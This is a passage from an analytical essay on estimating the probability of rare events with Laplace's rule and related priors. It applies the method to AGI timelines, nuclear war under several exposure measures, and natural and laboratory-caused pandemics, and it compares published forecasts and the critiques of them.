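Several readers criticized the model itself. One forum critic called it worthless because it implies that a failed year leaves researchers no closer to success, and denied that a "first trial" with a definite probability means anything. The critic argued that inventors in ancient Greece would not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked on it for centuries. By the early nineteenth century a bulb had become possible, and after decades of better materials and theory it was close to inevitable. Another participant replied that Thomas Edison tried thousands of plant fibres as filaments, each with much the same chance of working. The critic answered that Edison's search was a short stretch near the end of a long effort, and that a constant chance might fit that stretch but not the whole effort.

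Davidson grants that AI research is not a series of coin tosses but argues that the forecast doesn't require it to be, because the formula can be read as a set of beliefs about the total effort AGI will take. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those beliefs are a 25% chance that it takes less than a century, a 50% chance that it takes less than 299 years, and a 25% chance that it takes more than about 900. Readers can accept or dispute these figures without treating research as a series of trials.

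The last choice is the shape of the beliefs, which make 1957 the most likely single year for AGI. To test how much this mattered, Davidson modelled AGI as several independent goals that researchers must all reach, which makes early success very unlikely. With the chance of AGI within the first century held at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because the probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s moved to later years. Requiring researchers to complete the steps in order also raised the forecast, and after about 50 years the yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

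This answers the complaint about coin tosses but only part of the complaint about light bulbs. The models agree because none of them includes the number of goals that remain. If one goal is still unmet after 64 years, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of meeting it by 2036. A forecaster who knows that three independent goals are unmet, and applies the rule to each, would put the chance of meeting all three by then at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The critic's inventors differed in how many goals they had left. A person who knew the state of glass-blowing, vacuum pumps and electrical theory in 1800 could have said a good deal about how far off the light bulb was, but Davidson's isolated forecaster is designed to know nothing of this kind.

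One academic reviewer argued that a breakthrough, a hostile government or an attack by a rival country would change the chance per trial, so the forecaster would have to set the inputs again. The same reviewer disliked reducing so much uncertainty to one probability, which hides how little confidence lies behind it, and preferred to keep a set of weighted probabilities and choose actions that limit regret. Davidson replied that the simplest version should come first, and that comparing ways of deciding would need a model of what people could do about AGI and what it would be worth. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), by the economist Robin Hanson, begins by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the outset with papers that scatter them throughout. Readers of Davidson's report do have to search for the assumptions behind the compute figure, which depends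 on a first-trial probability, a typical growth rate, an exchange rate and two spending levels.

### Six years later

The forecast can now include the years from 2021 to 2026. If they count as failures, n rises from 64 to 70 and k falls from 16 to 10.

| First-trial probability | 2021 to 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | 2027 to 2036, seen from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
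| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Every row has fallen by three eighths, because N + n + k − 1 stays the same as future years become past ones. At 1/300 the central estimate is now 10/379. Nearly all of the fall comes from the shorter horizon. The single-year chance has fallen only from 1/364 to 1/370, and a fresh 16-year forecast, to the end of 2042, would still give 4.2%. Davidson had already calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would bring the combined central figure down from 8% to 4.6%.

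With trials defined by research effort, the estimate falls from 8.0% to 5.0% if the field has kept growing by 11% a year. With trials defined by compute, the estimate is harder to update because spending has grown faster than assumed. Davidson's cautious case assumed that the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train, so an increase expected to take 16 years took about three.

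Faster growth in compute adds failed trials as well as future ones, so the forecast depends on how much growth is left. Suppose the largest run in December 2026 uses a thousand times the compute of GPT-3. At the exchange rate above, that makes 226 failed trials. One more tenfold increase by 2036 would give a 2% chance of AGI, and three would give 6%. A forecaster who uses compute as the trial unit has to predict whether companies will keep multiplying their spending, and that prediction can change the estimate threefold.

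All these updates leave out what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson gave this as a reason to think the near-term figures were too high, since AI systems then fell far short of people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. Their ability to do scientific research looks very different at the end of 2026. The isolated forecaster, who learns only that AGI has not arrived, has lowered the estimate over six years in which anyone watching the systems had reason to raise it.

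Some people dispute that AGI has yet to arrive. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that existing language models had already achieved its most important parts. Davidson's definition is stricter, because it covers virtually any cognitive task and limits cost. But people could still disagree about what "virtually any" includes, and Davidson admits that the method for choosing a first-trial probability is too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition.

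Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that some system already meets the definition. The formula then applies only to the other 70%, so the chance that AGI exists by the end of 2036 is 30% plus 70% of 2.6%, or about 32%. Leaving out the three years from 2024 to 2026 as doubtful would only change 10/379 to 10/376. Counting any one of them as the year AGI arrived would make the probability 100%.

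## How likely is nuclear war, counted in different ways?

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war between August 1945 and the start of December 2026. American forces attacked Iran in June 2025 and again for months from February 2026. According to Cook, they did not strike the buried site at Pickaxe Mountain, which may be too deep for conventional bombs to reach. The table applies the time-invariant rule to the record since 1945, first using calendar time from four start dates and then using three other measures of exposure.

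| Clock | Counting starts | Past exposure | Exposure expected by December 2036 | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Last use, August 1945 | 81 | 10 more | 1.2% | 11% |
| Calendar years | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 77 | 10 more | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| Calendar years | End of the Soviet Union, December 1991 | 35 | 10 more | 2.8% | 22% |
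| Calendar years | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | 4.8 | 10 more | 17% | 68% |
| Warhead-years | August 1945 | 2.56 million | 122,000 more | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Pairs of nuclear rivals × years | August 1949 | 242 | 50 more | 2.0% | 17% |
| Crises, at the average pace since 1945 | August 1945 | 4 | 0.5 more | 1.2% | 11% |
| Crises, at the pace since 2022 | August 1945 | 4 | 4.2 more | 9.4% | 51% |

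The highest ten-year estimate is fifteen times the lowest.

### Four dates on the calendar

Any start date in the first decade of the nuclear age gives a similar estimate. Counting from 1949, to include only years when at least two countries had nuclear weapons, raises the ten-year estimate by half a percentage point, and counting from 1955 raises it to 12.3%.

Starting the count in 1991 doubles the estimate. People who start there usually believe the danger fell when the Cold War ended, but if it did, they should still count the 46 earlier years, just as the museum's forecaster should count the years before the new alarms.

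Not everyone agrees that the danger fell. Peter Scoblic, who studies nuclear strategy at the think tank New America, points to the collapse of several arms control treaties, American missile defences that Russia sees as support for a first strike, and new low-yield weapons that some experts consider easier to use. If the world has become more dangerous, the early years are a poor guide to the current risk, and a later start date makes more sense.

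The 68% estimate from a 2022 start is hard to take seriously. On 10 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion, the same method would have given a 96% chance of nuclear use within a year. The war was a real change, unlike a burst of newspaper coverage, but Russia already had thousands of warheads and a long history of confrontation with the West. Almost five years of war have passed without nuclear use, and a forecaster can treat that as evidence that Russia is less likely to use nuclear weapons without ignoring the decades before the war.

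### Counting warheads

A warhead-year is one warhead in existence for one year. No source gives the total, but published stockpile figures allow a rough estimate. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the American environmental group NRDC, lists 6 warheads at the end of 1945 and 15,468 at the end of 1959. Adding the year-end figures for 1945 to 1959 gives about 45,000 warhead-years, excluding the much smaller Soviet arsenal. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the world total at more than 70,000 warheads at its peak in 1986 and more than 17,000 in 2013, including retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. *World nuclear forces* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 12,187 for January 2026.

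Straight lines between these points give 2.56 million warhead-years since 1945. If the stockpile stays at 12,187, the next ten years will add about 122,000, so the chance of nuclear use in that time is

122,000/(2,560,000 + 122,000) = 4.5%

The straight lines are crude, but the estimate is 6.0% if the true total is a quarter lower and 3.7% if it is a quarter higher. The future stockpile is also uncertain. SIPRI expects that new warheads will soon outnumber dismantled ones, and growth to 15,000 warheads by 2036 would raise the estimate to 5.0%.

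The estimate is low because the world's arsenals were so much larger in the past. About three fifths of all warhead-years came before the end of 1991, so a year without nuclear war late in the Cold War counts for far more than one since. Counting warhead-years only from December 1991 gives a 10.5% probability of nuclear war in the next ten years, about half the estimate from counting calendar time from the same date.

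The assumption behind this clock is that each warhead adds the same danger each year. That may be right for accidents. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two nuclear bombs went through three of the four steps needed to arm it. More bombs in the air meant more chances of such an accident. The assumption is much less convincing for a deliberate decision to use a weapon, which needs only one leader and one warhead. The clock makes 1986 about three times as dangerous as 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. It also gives almost no weight to the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, since the United States and Russia own about 86% of the world's warheads.

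### Counting rivals

If the danger comes from confrontations between nuclear-armed states, a natural unit is one pair of rivals for one year. The forecaster then has to decide which states count as rivals. In the table, the United States, Britain and France count as one side of a pair with Moscow, starting in 1949. The other pairs are the United States and China since 1964; China and the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1991; India and Pakistan, and India and China, since the nuclear tests of 1998; and the United States and North Korea since 2006. That makes 242 pair-years so far and five pairs today.

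Other lists of pairs make little difference. Pairing Britain and France separately with Russia gives 16% for the next ten years instead of 17%. Counting all 36 possible pairs among the nine nuclear states, including allies who will never fight, gives 20% if Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, is counted from 1967. All these figures are higher than the 11% from counting calendar time because there are more pairs now, and so more trials per year, than in the 1950s.

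This clock leaves out nuclear attacks on countries that have no nuclear weapons, such as an American strike on Iran or a Russian strike on Ukrainian troops. Yet its estimate for nuclear use between rivals is higher than the calendar's estimate for any nuclear use. No forecaster can consistently believe both figures, since nuclear use between rivals is one kind of nuclear use.

### Counting crises

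Bunn lists four occasions on which the world may have come close to nuclear war: the Berlin Crisis of 1961, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Russia's war on Ukraine in 2022, and the air and missile battle between India and Pakistan in 2025. None of them led to nuclear use, so if these are the trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1/6 chance that the next one will.

To forecast the risk over a period of time, the forecaster also has to estimate how many crises it will contain. Four crises in 81 years is about half a crisis per decade, and 0.5/4.5 is 11%, the same as the calendar figure. The two match because, if crises continue at their historical average pace, the ratio of future to past exposure is the same in crises as in years. Even a historian who found 60 crises since 1945 would get 11%, if they expected crises to continue at that pace.

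Counting by crises gives a different estimate from counting by years only when the forecaster expects crises to become more or less frequent. Two of the four crises came in the last five years. At that pace, there would be about four more in the next ten years, and the estimate rises to 51%. That figure depends mostly on a guess about future politics based on two events.

### One group of forecasters in March 2022

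Between 6 and 10 March 2022, eight forecasters convened by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, estimated the risk that a given person in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. They wanted to know whether people should leave large cities, and concluded that the risk, about 24 in a million, was too low to justify leaving. They first estimated the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia. Pooling their forecasts by the geometric mean of odds gave 0.067% for the month, or 0.8% a year.

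One member, Nuño Sempere, published code for his own version of the calculation. It starts in 1953 and applies Laplace's rule to the 69 years up to 2022, which gives 1/71, or 1.41% a year. It converts this to 0.118% a month, then halves it to 0.059%. The code labels 1953 as the first year of Russian nuclear weapons, which is four years late, but starting in 1949 would have changed the annual estimate only from 1/71 to 1/75.

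The halving matters far more. Sempere's only explanation was a code comment that Laplace's rule tends to overestimate. Halving 1/71 gives 1/142 a year, and the more formal method of assuming half a virtual success would have given almost the same figure, 1/140. In Davidson's terms, the halving raised N, which expresses how rare the event seemed at the outset, from 2 to 73.

Several readers thought the result far too low for a month when Russia was fighting a large war next to NATO. One suggested that the month must be at least ten times as dangerous as average, and perhaps a hundred times. A forecaster from the group replied that the possible multiple depends on how surprising the war was, because an average already includes the dangerous months. If months like March 2022 were a hundred times as dangerous as average, they could make up no more than 1% of all months, since otherwise they would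 account for more than all of the risk. The forecaster thought that anyone watching Russia should have given a serious worsening a chance of more than 10%, which would limit the multiple to about ten. The group also offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that the hundredfold figure, a 6.7% chance of an exchange within the month, was wrong.

### A nuclear expert's objections

Scoblic published a critique of the forecast and, reluctantly, a rival one that made the risk to a Londoner about fifteen times as high. Little of that gap comes from the chance of war. Scoblic put the yearly probability of a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange at 1.25%, against the group's 0.8%. They disagreed more about the chance that London would be hit after a first exchange (65% against the group's 18%) and the chance that people paying attention would fail to get out in time (70% against 25%).

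Scoblic objected to the base rate mainly because there is hardly any history to take it from. No one has ever used a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed state, and Scoblic considered the case close to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where there are no past statistics for calculating a risk. The critique quotes the nuclear scholar James Acton, who has studied these weapons for more than 15 years, on the probability of use: "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude."

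Scoblic also thought the group had chosen the wrong event to start from. Conventional fighting would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange, and NATO and Russia have a long history of confrontation without direct fighting. Scoblic therefore estimated a 5% chance of a conventional war within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear, which multiply to 1.25%. The 5% is based on historical comparisons, though imperfect ones. The 25% came from an informal canvass of experts whose answers varied widely, so splitting the problem left most of the uncertainty in the second number.

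The group replied that Laplace's rule offers a place to start even here, and defended its 18% for London in a similar way. If a nuclear exchange could end in four ways (a single accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or escalation to cities such as London), someone with no other information would give each a 25% chance. Scoblic answered that the list could just as well separate containment on one battlefield, in one region, in all of Ukraine and in the neighbouring countries, and that dividing the outcomes this way can make a large war look as unlikely as one likes. Ada and Byron had the same difficulty with their seismograph. Scoblic also asked whether anyone had tested such methods on comparable rare events, which is a fair question about all the estimates in the table.

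Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) supplied a baseline that both sides used, though the group thought it too high and Scoblic too low. It begins with one wartime use in 74 years, or 1.4% a year, then gives reasons for distrusting that figure, above all that the United States had no nuclear-armed enemy in 1945. After averaging in expert surveys and forecasts, it arrives at 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. The 1.4% counts the bombings that opened the record, a practice that Sevilla and Erdil warn against, but leaving them out and adding one virtual success gives almost the same number, 1/75 or about 1.3%.

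### Zero, one or two events in 77 years

Later in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The group included 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts in various fields. They worked in teams, tried to persuade each other and wrote down their reasons.

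The teams disagreed about how many relevant events had already occurred. The main question was about a nuclear catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. None has occurred, so the most common count was zero. Other forecasters counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event or two. Others excluded the Second World War as exceptional and also got zero. One team wrote that these choices produce "probability estimates that differ by an order of magnitude, or even more."

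Laplace's rule gives 1.3% a year for no events in 77 years, 2.5% for one and 3.8% for two, so the count alone triples the estimate. Some of those who counted zero used the rule of three, under which an event that has not occurred in n trials probably has a chance below 3/n per trial. If the chance were 3/n, n trials without the event would be only about 5% likely. For 77 years the rule gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year, and a forecaster who uses that limit as an estimate will get about three times Laplace's figure for zero events.

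| Event | Median superforecaster | Median nuclear expert |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people, by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |

In the top row, both groups gave less than half the 9.3% that Laplace's rule gives for eight years after 77 without the event, though only four nuclear experts answered that question. The gap is much larger for the catastrophe by 2100. Applying the rule to the 78 years ahead, with no catastrophes so far, gives 50%, while the medians were 4% and 8%. The forecasters didn't treat the catastrophe as a simple repeated trial. Many of them argued that killing a tenth of humanity would take either a very large attack on cities or a severe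 nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail, and they disagreed about how likely that was.

They also disagreed about how the risk was spread over time. One team described two camps, in which one spread the probability evenly over the years and the other believed that the period up to the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous. The second camp had, in effect, restarted the count at the invasion of Ukraine.

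### What near misses add

Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that counting only the years without nuclear war ignores most of the evidence. Each year since 1955 can be treated as the toss of a coin of unknown bias, with heads meaning nuclear war. By 2021 the coin had landed tails 66 times. If it fell flat every time, it is probably weighted heavily towards tails. If it sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, heads is more likely than the count suggests. Hellman says it teetered in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

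The supersonic airliner Concorde shows how this can work. It had never had a fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane went down. Concorde had made so few flights that this one crash moved it from the safest airliner to the most dangerous, measured by fatal crash rate. But its tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary jets, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. The first two steps of the accident had already happened many times, and engineers could have estimated the probabilities of the other two from fires on other aircraft.

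Hellman applies the idea to nuclear war and estimates a risk of about 1% a year, by which he means between a third of a percent and 3%. He rules out 10% a year because the chance of going 66 years without a nuclear war would then be only 0.1%. He also rules out 0.1% a year, since nuclear war would then take about a thousand years to occur on average. If a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis happened every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in war.

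This last step depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Fifteen such crises would probably produce a war only if each had at least a 4.5% chance of doing so. Hellman reports that people who were in the room disagreed widely about the danger.

| Estimate of the danger in 1962 | Chance of war | Yearly risk, at one such crisis in 66 years | Chance of war in fifteen such crises |
|---|---|---|---|
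| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | 1% | 0.015% | 14% |
| President Kennedy, lower figure | 33% | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| President Kennedy, upper figure | 50% | 0.8% | Over 99.9% |

Kennedy's figures fall within Hellman's range. Bundy's is less than one-twentieth of the range's lowest value. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

In 2002 a member of a Soviet submarine's crew said that its captain, under attack from American practice depth charges, had ordered the crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him down. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable guess for the chance that the submarine would have fired. But Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, cite other accounts in which the submarine never came close to firing. Baum and his colleagues collected 60 incidents that might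 have led to nuclear war, but declined to calculate a probability from them because experts disagree about how close the incidents came. One study they cite argues that many came quite close, and another argues that none has come close since 1945.

The same incident can also be evidence of safety. Rethink Priorities notes that many of the false alarms on this list ended when officers found no other sign of an attack and concluded that a machine had failed. That may show luck or that the checks work. An earlier study it cites used the frequency of near misses to estimate the risk of accidental war between the United States and Russia, with a median of 0.9% a year and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%.

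In the discussion under Scoblic's critique, the Samotsvety side estimated the risk by counting close calls without judging how close each one came. It used a list of 16 since 1953. Laplace's rule gives a 17/71 (24%) chance that a year will contain a close call and a 1/18 chance that a close call will end in a nuclear detonation. Multiplying these gives 1.3% a year, but the calculation gave 1.4% because it used 5.8% for 1/18 instead of 5.6%.

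The answer would have been almost the same with any other list. For c close calls in n years, the calculation is

(c + 1)/(n + 2) × 1/(c + 2) = (c + 1)/(c + 2) × 1/(n + 2)

The last factor, 1/(n + 2), is Laplace's estimate from the calendar, which was 1/71, or 1.4%. The factor before it is 17/18 for 16 close calls and 61/62 for 60. A longer list means more chances for war to start, but since none of them led to war, it also makes each one look less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel. Near misses can move the estimate away from the calendar's only if the forecaster judges how close they came to war, or expects more or fewer of them in future. The group made such a judgement at the end, suggesting that better warning systems and long experience of false alarms could make the true figure for an ordinary year ten times lower.

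## How likely is an unprecedented pandemic, counted in different ways?

Ordinary pandemics have happened often enough that forecasters can estimate their frequency from their dates. A pandemic that began with a virus altered in a laboratory has probably never happened, so estimates of its probability depend far more on the trial unit and start date.

### Pandemics that have happened before

Sevilla and Erdil found three pandemics on record that killed more than 3% of the world's population. The earliest was the Antonine Plague, which reached the Roman Empire in about 165. Because the record starts with that plague, they leave it out of the count, as they did with the first earthquake in Chile, and then add one virtual success. With 1,861 years behind and ten ahead, the chance of another such pandemic by December 2036 is

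1 − (1,861/1,871)³ = 1.6%

Adding one pandemic to the list would raise the estimate to 2.1%, and removing one would lower it to 1.1%. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 is a borderline case because it killed 20 to 100 million people, roughly 1% to 5% of humanity.

This calculation assumes that the rate has stayed the same since Roman times. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, let it vary. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, stopping there because vaccines and new drugs cut many later epidemics short. They measured each epidemic's intensity by the share of the world's population it killed per year, which was 5.7 per thousand for the 1918 flu.

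They found that a single curve described the intensities over the whole period, and that the curve falls slowly. An epidemic ten times as intense as another is only about five times as rare. On their fitted curve, about one epidemic in 285 is as intense as the 1918 flu. The number of new epidemics per year, by contrast, varied ninefold. If n epidemics occur in a year and each has a chance H of being that intense, the chance of at least one is

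1 − (1 − H)ⁿ

Marani and colleagues averaged this over successive 20-year periods. In effect, each epidemic is a trial, and some years contain more trials than others. The table shows their results converted to the chance, over ten years, of an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 flu.

| Rate of new epidemics | Average gap between such epidemics | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Highest since 1600 | 53 years | 17% |
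| Around 1918 | 91 years | 10% |
| Constant since 1600 | 235 years | 4.2% |
| As in 2000–2019 | 400 years | 2.5% |
| Three times the 2000–2019 rate | 127 years | 7.6% |

The last row reflects evidence that new diseases emerged more and more often between 1940 and 2000, partly because people were changing the environment. A forecaster who expects that trend to continue gets an estimate three times as high as one who expects the next decade to resemble the last two. Better reporting may also explain some of the variation, especially in the early centuries.

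The definition of the event matters as much as the window. COVID-19 killed about 0.33 people per thousand per year. At the 2000–2019 rate, an epidemic that intense comes once in 59 years, so the chance of one in a decade is 16%. But lockdowns and quarantines kept deaths down, and Marani and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 might have killed eight times as many people without them. An epidemic eight times as intense comes once in 209 years, so the chance of one in a decade is 4.7%.

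### An engineered pandemic, counted in years

Suppose for now that no engineered pathogen has ever caused a pandemic. One possible start date is 1973, when biologists first copied spliced DNA inside bacteria. With that date, the time-invariant rule gives a probability of 10/(53 + 10), or 16%, for such a pandemic in the next ten years.

A later start date is September 2011. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that month about making H5N1 bird flu contagious between ferrets, mammals that researchers use as a model for human flu. Counting from then gives 10/(15.25 + 10), or 40%.

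The argument for starting in 2011 is that the genetic engineers of the 1970s could not have made a pandemic virus if they had tried, so their clean record is weak evidence about today's risk. But the record since 2011 is so short that a 40% estimate comes mostly from the rule's flat prior.

Counting calendar years also ignores how much of this research was being done at the time. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the US government paused new funding for experiments of this kind from October 2014 to December 2017. Excluding that whole period raises the estimate only from 40% to 45%, and it would be wrong to do so because the pause did not apply to laboratories funded by other governments.

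Counting laboratory-years (one laboratory doing this work for one year) allows for such changes. In 2015 Fouchier put the number of laboratories that had worked on airborne bird flu at just over a handful. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts 14 in 2017. If six laboratories did this work until 2015 and 14 have done it since 2017, the record contains about 180 laboratory-years, and the next ten years will add 140. The estimate is 140/(180 + 140), or 44%.

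Switching the trial unit has barely changed the estimate, because the number of laboratories has not grown much relative to the length of the record. If the number of laboratories doubled tomorrow, the estimate would be 61%.

### Counting infections instead of pandemics

A forecaster can avoid the flat prior by breaking the event into steps, some of which have happened. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby did this in the journal *mBio* for an accidental pandemic, in which a laboratory worker must catch the virus and then start a chain of infections that spreads worldwide.

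*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the chance of an infection from two US records of work at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. The first covers laboratories registered to hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most tightly. These laboratories had 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. In the second, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) recorded 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker-year of 2,000 hours.

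The second step is for an infection with a transmissible flu virus to escape control. A simulation had estimated the chance of this at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying the first step's probability by the wider range gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

These two results differ by much more than the apparent factor of five. Based on the NIAID record, a laboratory with five full-time workers would have a 5% chance of an infection each year, 25 times the figure from the first record. On average, 34 people had permission to enter each registered laboratory. For the two infection rates to agree, each of those people would have to spend only about 12 hours a year in high containment.

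That is possible for some of them, but there are other explanations. The 4 infections all come from level 3 laboratories, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include levels 2 and 4, because nobody had published separate figures. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore called 0.2% a lower bound. In addition, the NIAID record covers 1982 to 2003, and precautions may have improved since.

### Fouchier's 33 billion years

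In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier replied that historical averages are of little use for judging a laboratory built for this research. He began with the same 4 infections but divided them by 70,000 person-years, counting everyone with permission to enter, and then adjusted for the precautions at Erasmus. The result was less than one escape leading to further spread every 33 billion years, a risk he called "negligible".

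| | Lipsitch and Inglesby, by laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby, by worker | Fouchier, by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of exposure | One laboratory for a year | 2,000 hours of work | One person with access for a year |
| Chance of an infection | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that it spreads | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.6% | 1 in 4 trillion to 1 in 330 billion |

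Ten people had access to the Erasmus facility, so the risk for the whole laboratory is ten times the figure in the last column. This laboratory-wide risk is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's risk per laboratory-year. Each step in Fouchier's calculation accounts for part of the difference.

| Step | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| Count people with access (10 at Erasmus, against an average of 34) | 3.4 |
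| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none, as fewer than one | 4 |
| Allow for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Allow for vaccination, at 65% effectiveness | 2.9 |
| Allow for antiviral drugs after an exposure, at 80% effectiveness | 5 |
| Assume that a vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 |
| Assume that quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 |
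| Assume that the virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 |

Only the first step changes the unit, and it contributes a factor of 3.4. The second changes which events count. The other six are judgements about the precautions and the virus, and together they lower the estimated risk by a factor of almost three million.

The unit matters more when comparing the two worker-based figures. The units sound alike, but Fouchier's person-year is a year of permission to enter, while the NIAID worker-year is 2,000 hours of work. Before any adjustment for Erasmus, the rate is 1 infection in 17,500 person-years in the select-agent record and 1 in about 106 worker-years in the NIAID record, a 165-fold difference.

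### The reply

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to nearly every step. They preferred to count hours worked, because people with permission to enter a laboratory vary greatly in how much time they spend there. They also knew of no evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteria laboratories. If a forecaster counts only viruses, they argued, the forecaster should also remove the years spent on bacteria from the denominator and use the rule of three to set the upper limit. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years included, that limit is 0.15%, only slightly below the original 0.2%.

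This objection is right. The time-invariant rule gives an estimate of roughly one in 2,044 after 2,044 clear laboratory-years, but Fouchier used that figure as a ceiling. Workers had also caught viruses in high-containment laboratories outside the United States, and infections with the SARS virus led to outbreaks in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called both the factor of 10 for extra precautions and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. Based on clinical studies, they thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They added that workers in the historical record had often already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier had counted part of that protection twice. All three accidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recently disclosed involved staff who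 sent material out of high containment believing it was harmless, and precautions in the laboratory that sends material do not protect the workers who receive it.

The weakest part of Fouchier's calculation may be that it multiplies the effects of the precautions as if they failed independently. Both the drugs and the quarantine work only if someone notices the exposure. If every exposure is noticed, together they lower the risk by a factor of 500. If one in ten goes unnoticed, they lower it by a factor of less than 10, which makes the final risk about 50 times higher. Fouchier thought unnoticed exposures were unlikely because staff and electronic alarms monitor the equipment. But Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that found most laboratory infections had no identifiable cause.

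They also pointed out that when a calculation gives an extremely small probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than its result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's analysis fails, and that if it does, the true risk is the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 0.01% per laboratory-year. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's estimate. The figure of 33 billion years is therefore useful only to someone who is almost certain of all eight steps.

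Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, later accepted three of these points: the factor of 10 needed more analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu subtypes, and biosafety measures could not stop someone from removing a virus on purpose. Fouchier did not withdraw the conclusion. In the same letter, Fouchier also replied to Lynn Klotz, who wanted to multiply the risk by 300 to cover 30 laboratories over ten years, by objecting that there were far fewer laboratories. Their estimates of the chance of onward spread differed by much more than a factor of 300. Klotz put it at 10% and Fouchier at about 1 in 100,000.

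### The same ten years on every count

The next table applies each estimate to 14 laboratories over ten years. The row for hours worked assumes that each laboratory does 4,000 hours of this work a year.

| Basis | Chance of a pandemic in ten years |
|---|---|
| Time-invariant rule, no pandemic in 180 laboratory-years | 44% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, by hours worked | 13% to 81% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, by laboratory-years | 1.4% to 13% |
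| Fouchier, if every laboratory matched Erasmus | Below 1 in 240 million |

The past 180 laboratory-years without a pandemic are some reason to doubt the upper end of the second row, because at 0.6% per worker-year the chance of that record would have been about 11%. They are no reason to prefer the third row to the fourth, because under either there would almost certainly have been no pandemic.

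*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses a more detailed study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to reach a range similar to the one in the third row. Gryphon estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic from American research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Doubling this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplying by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research is American, gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or 0.16% to 7.7% over ten years.

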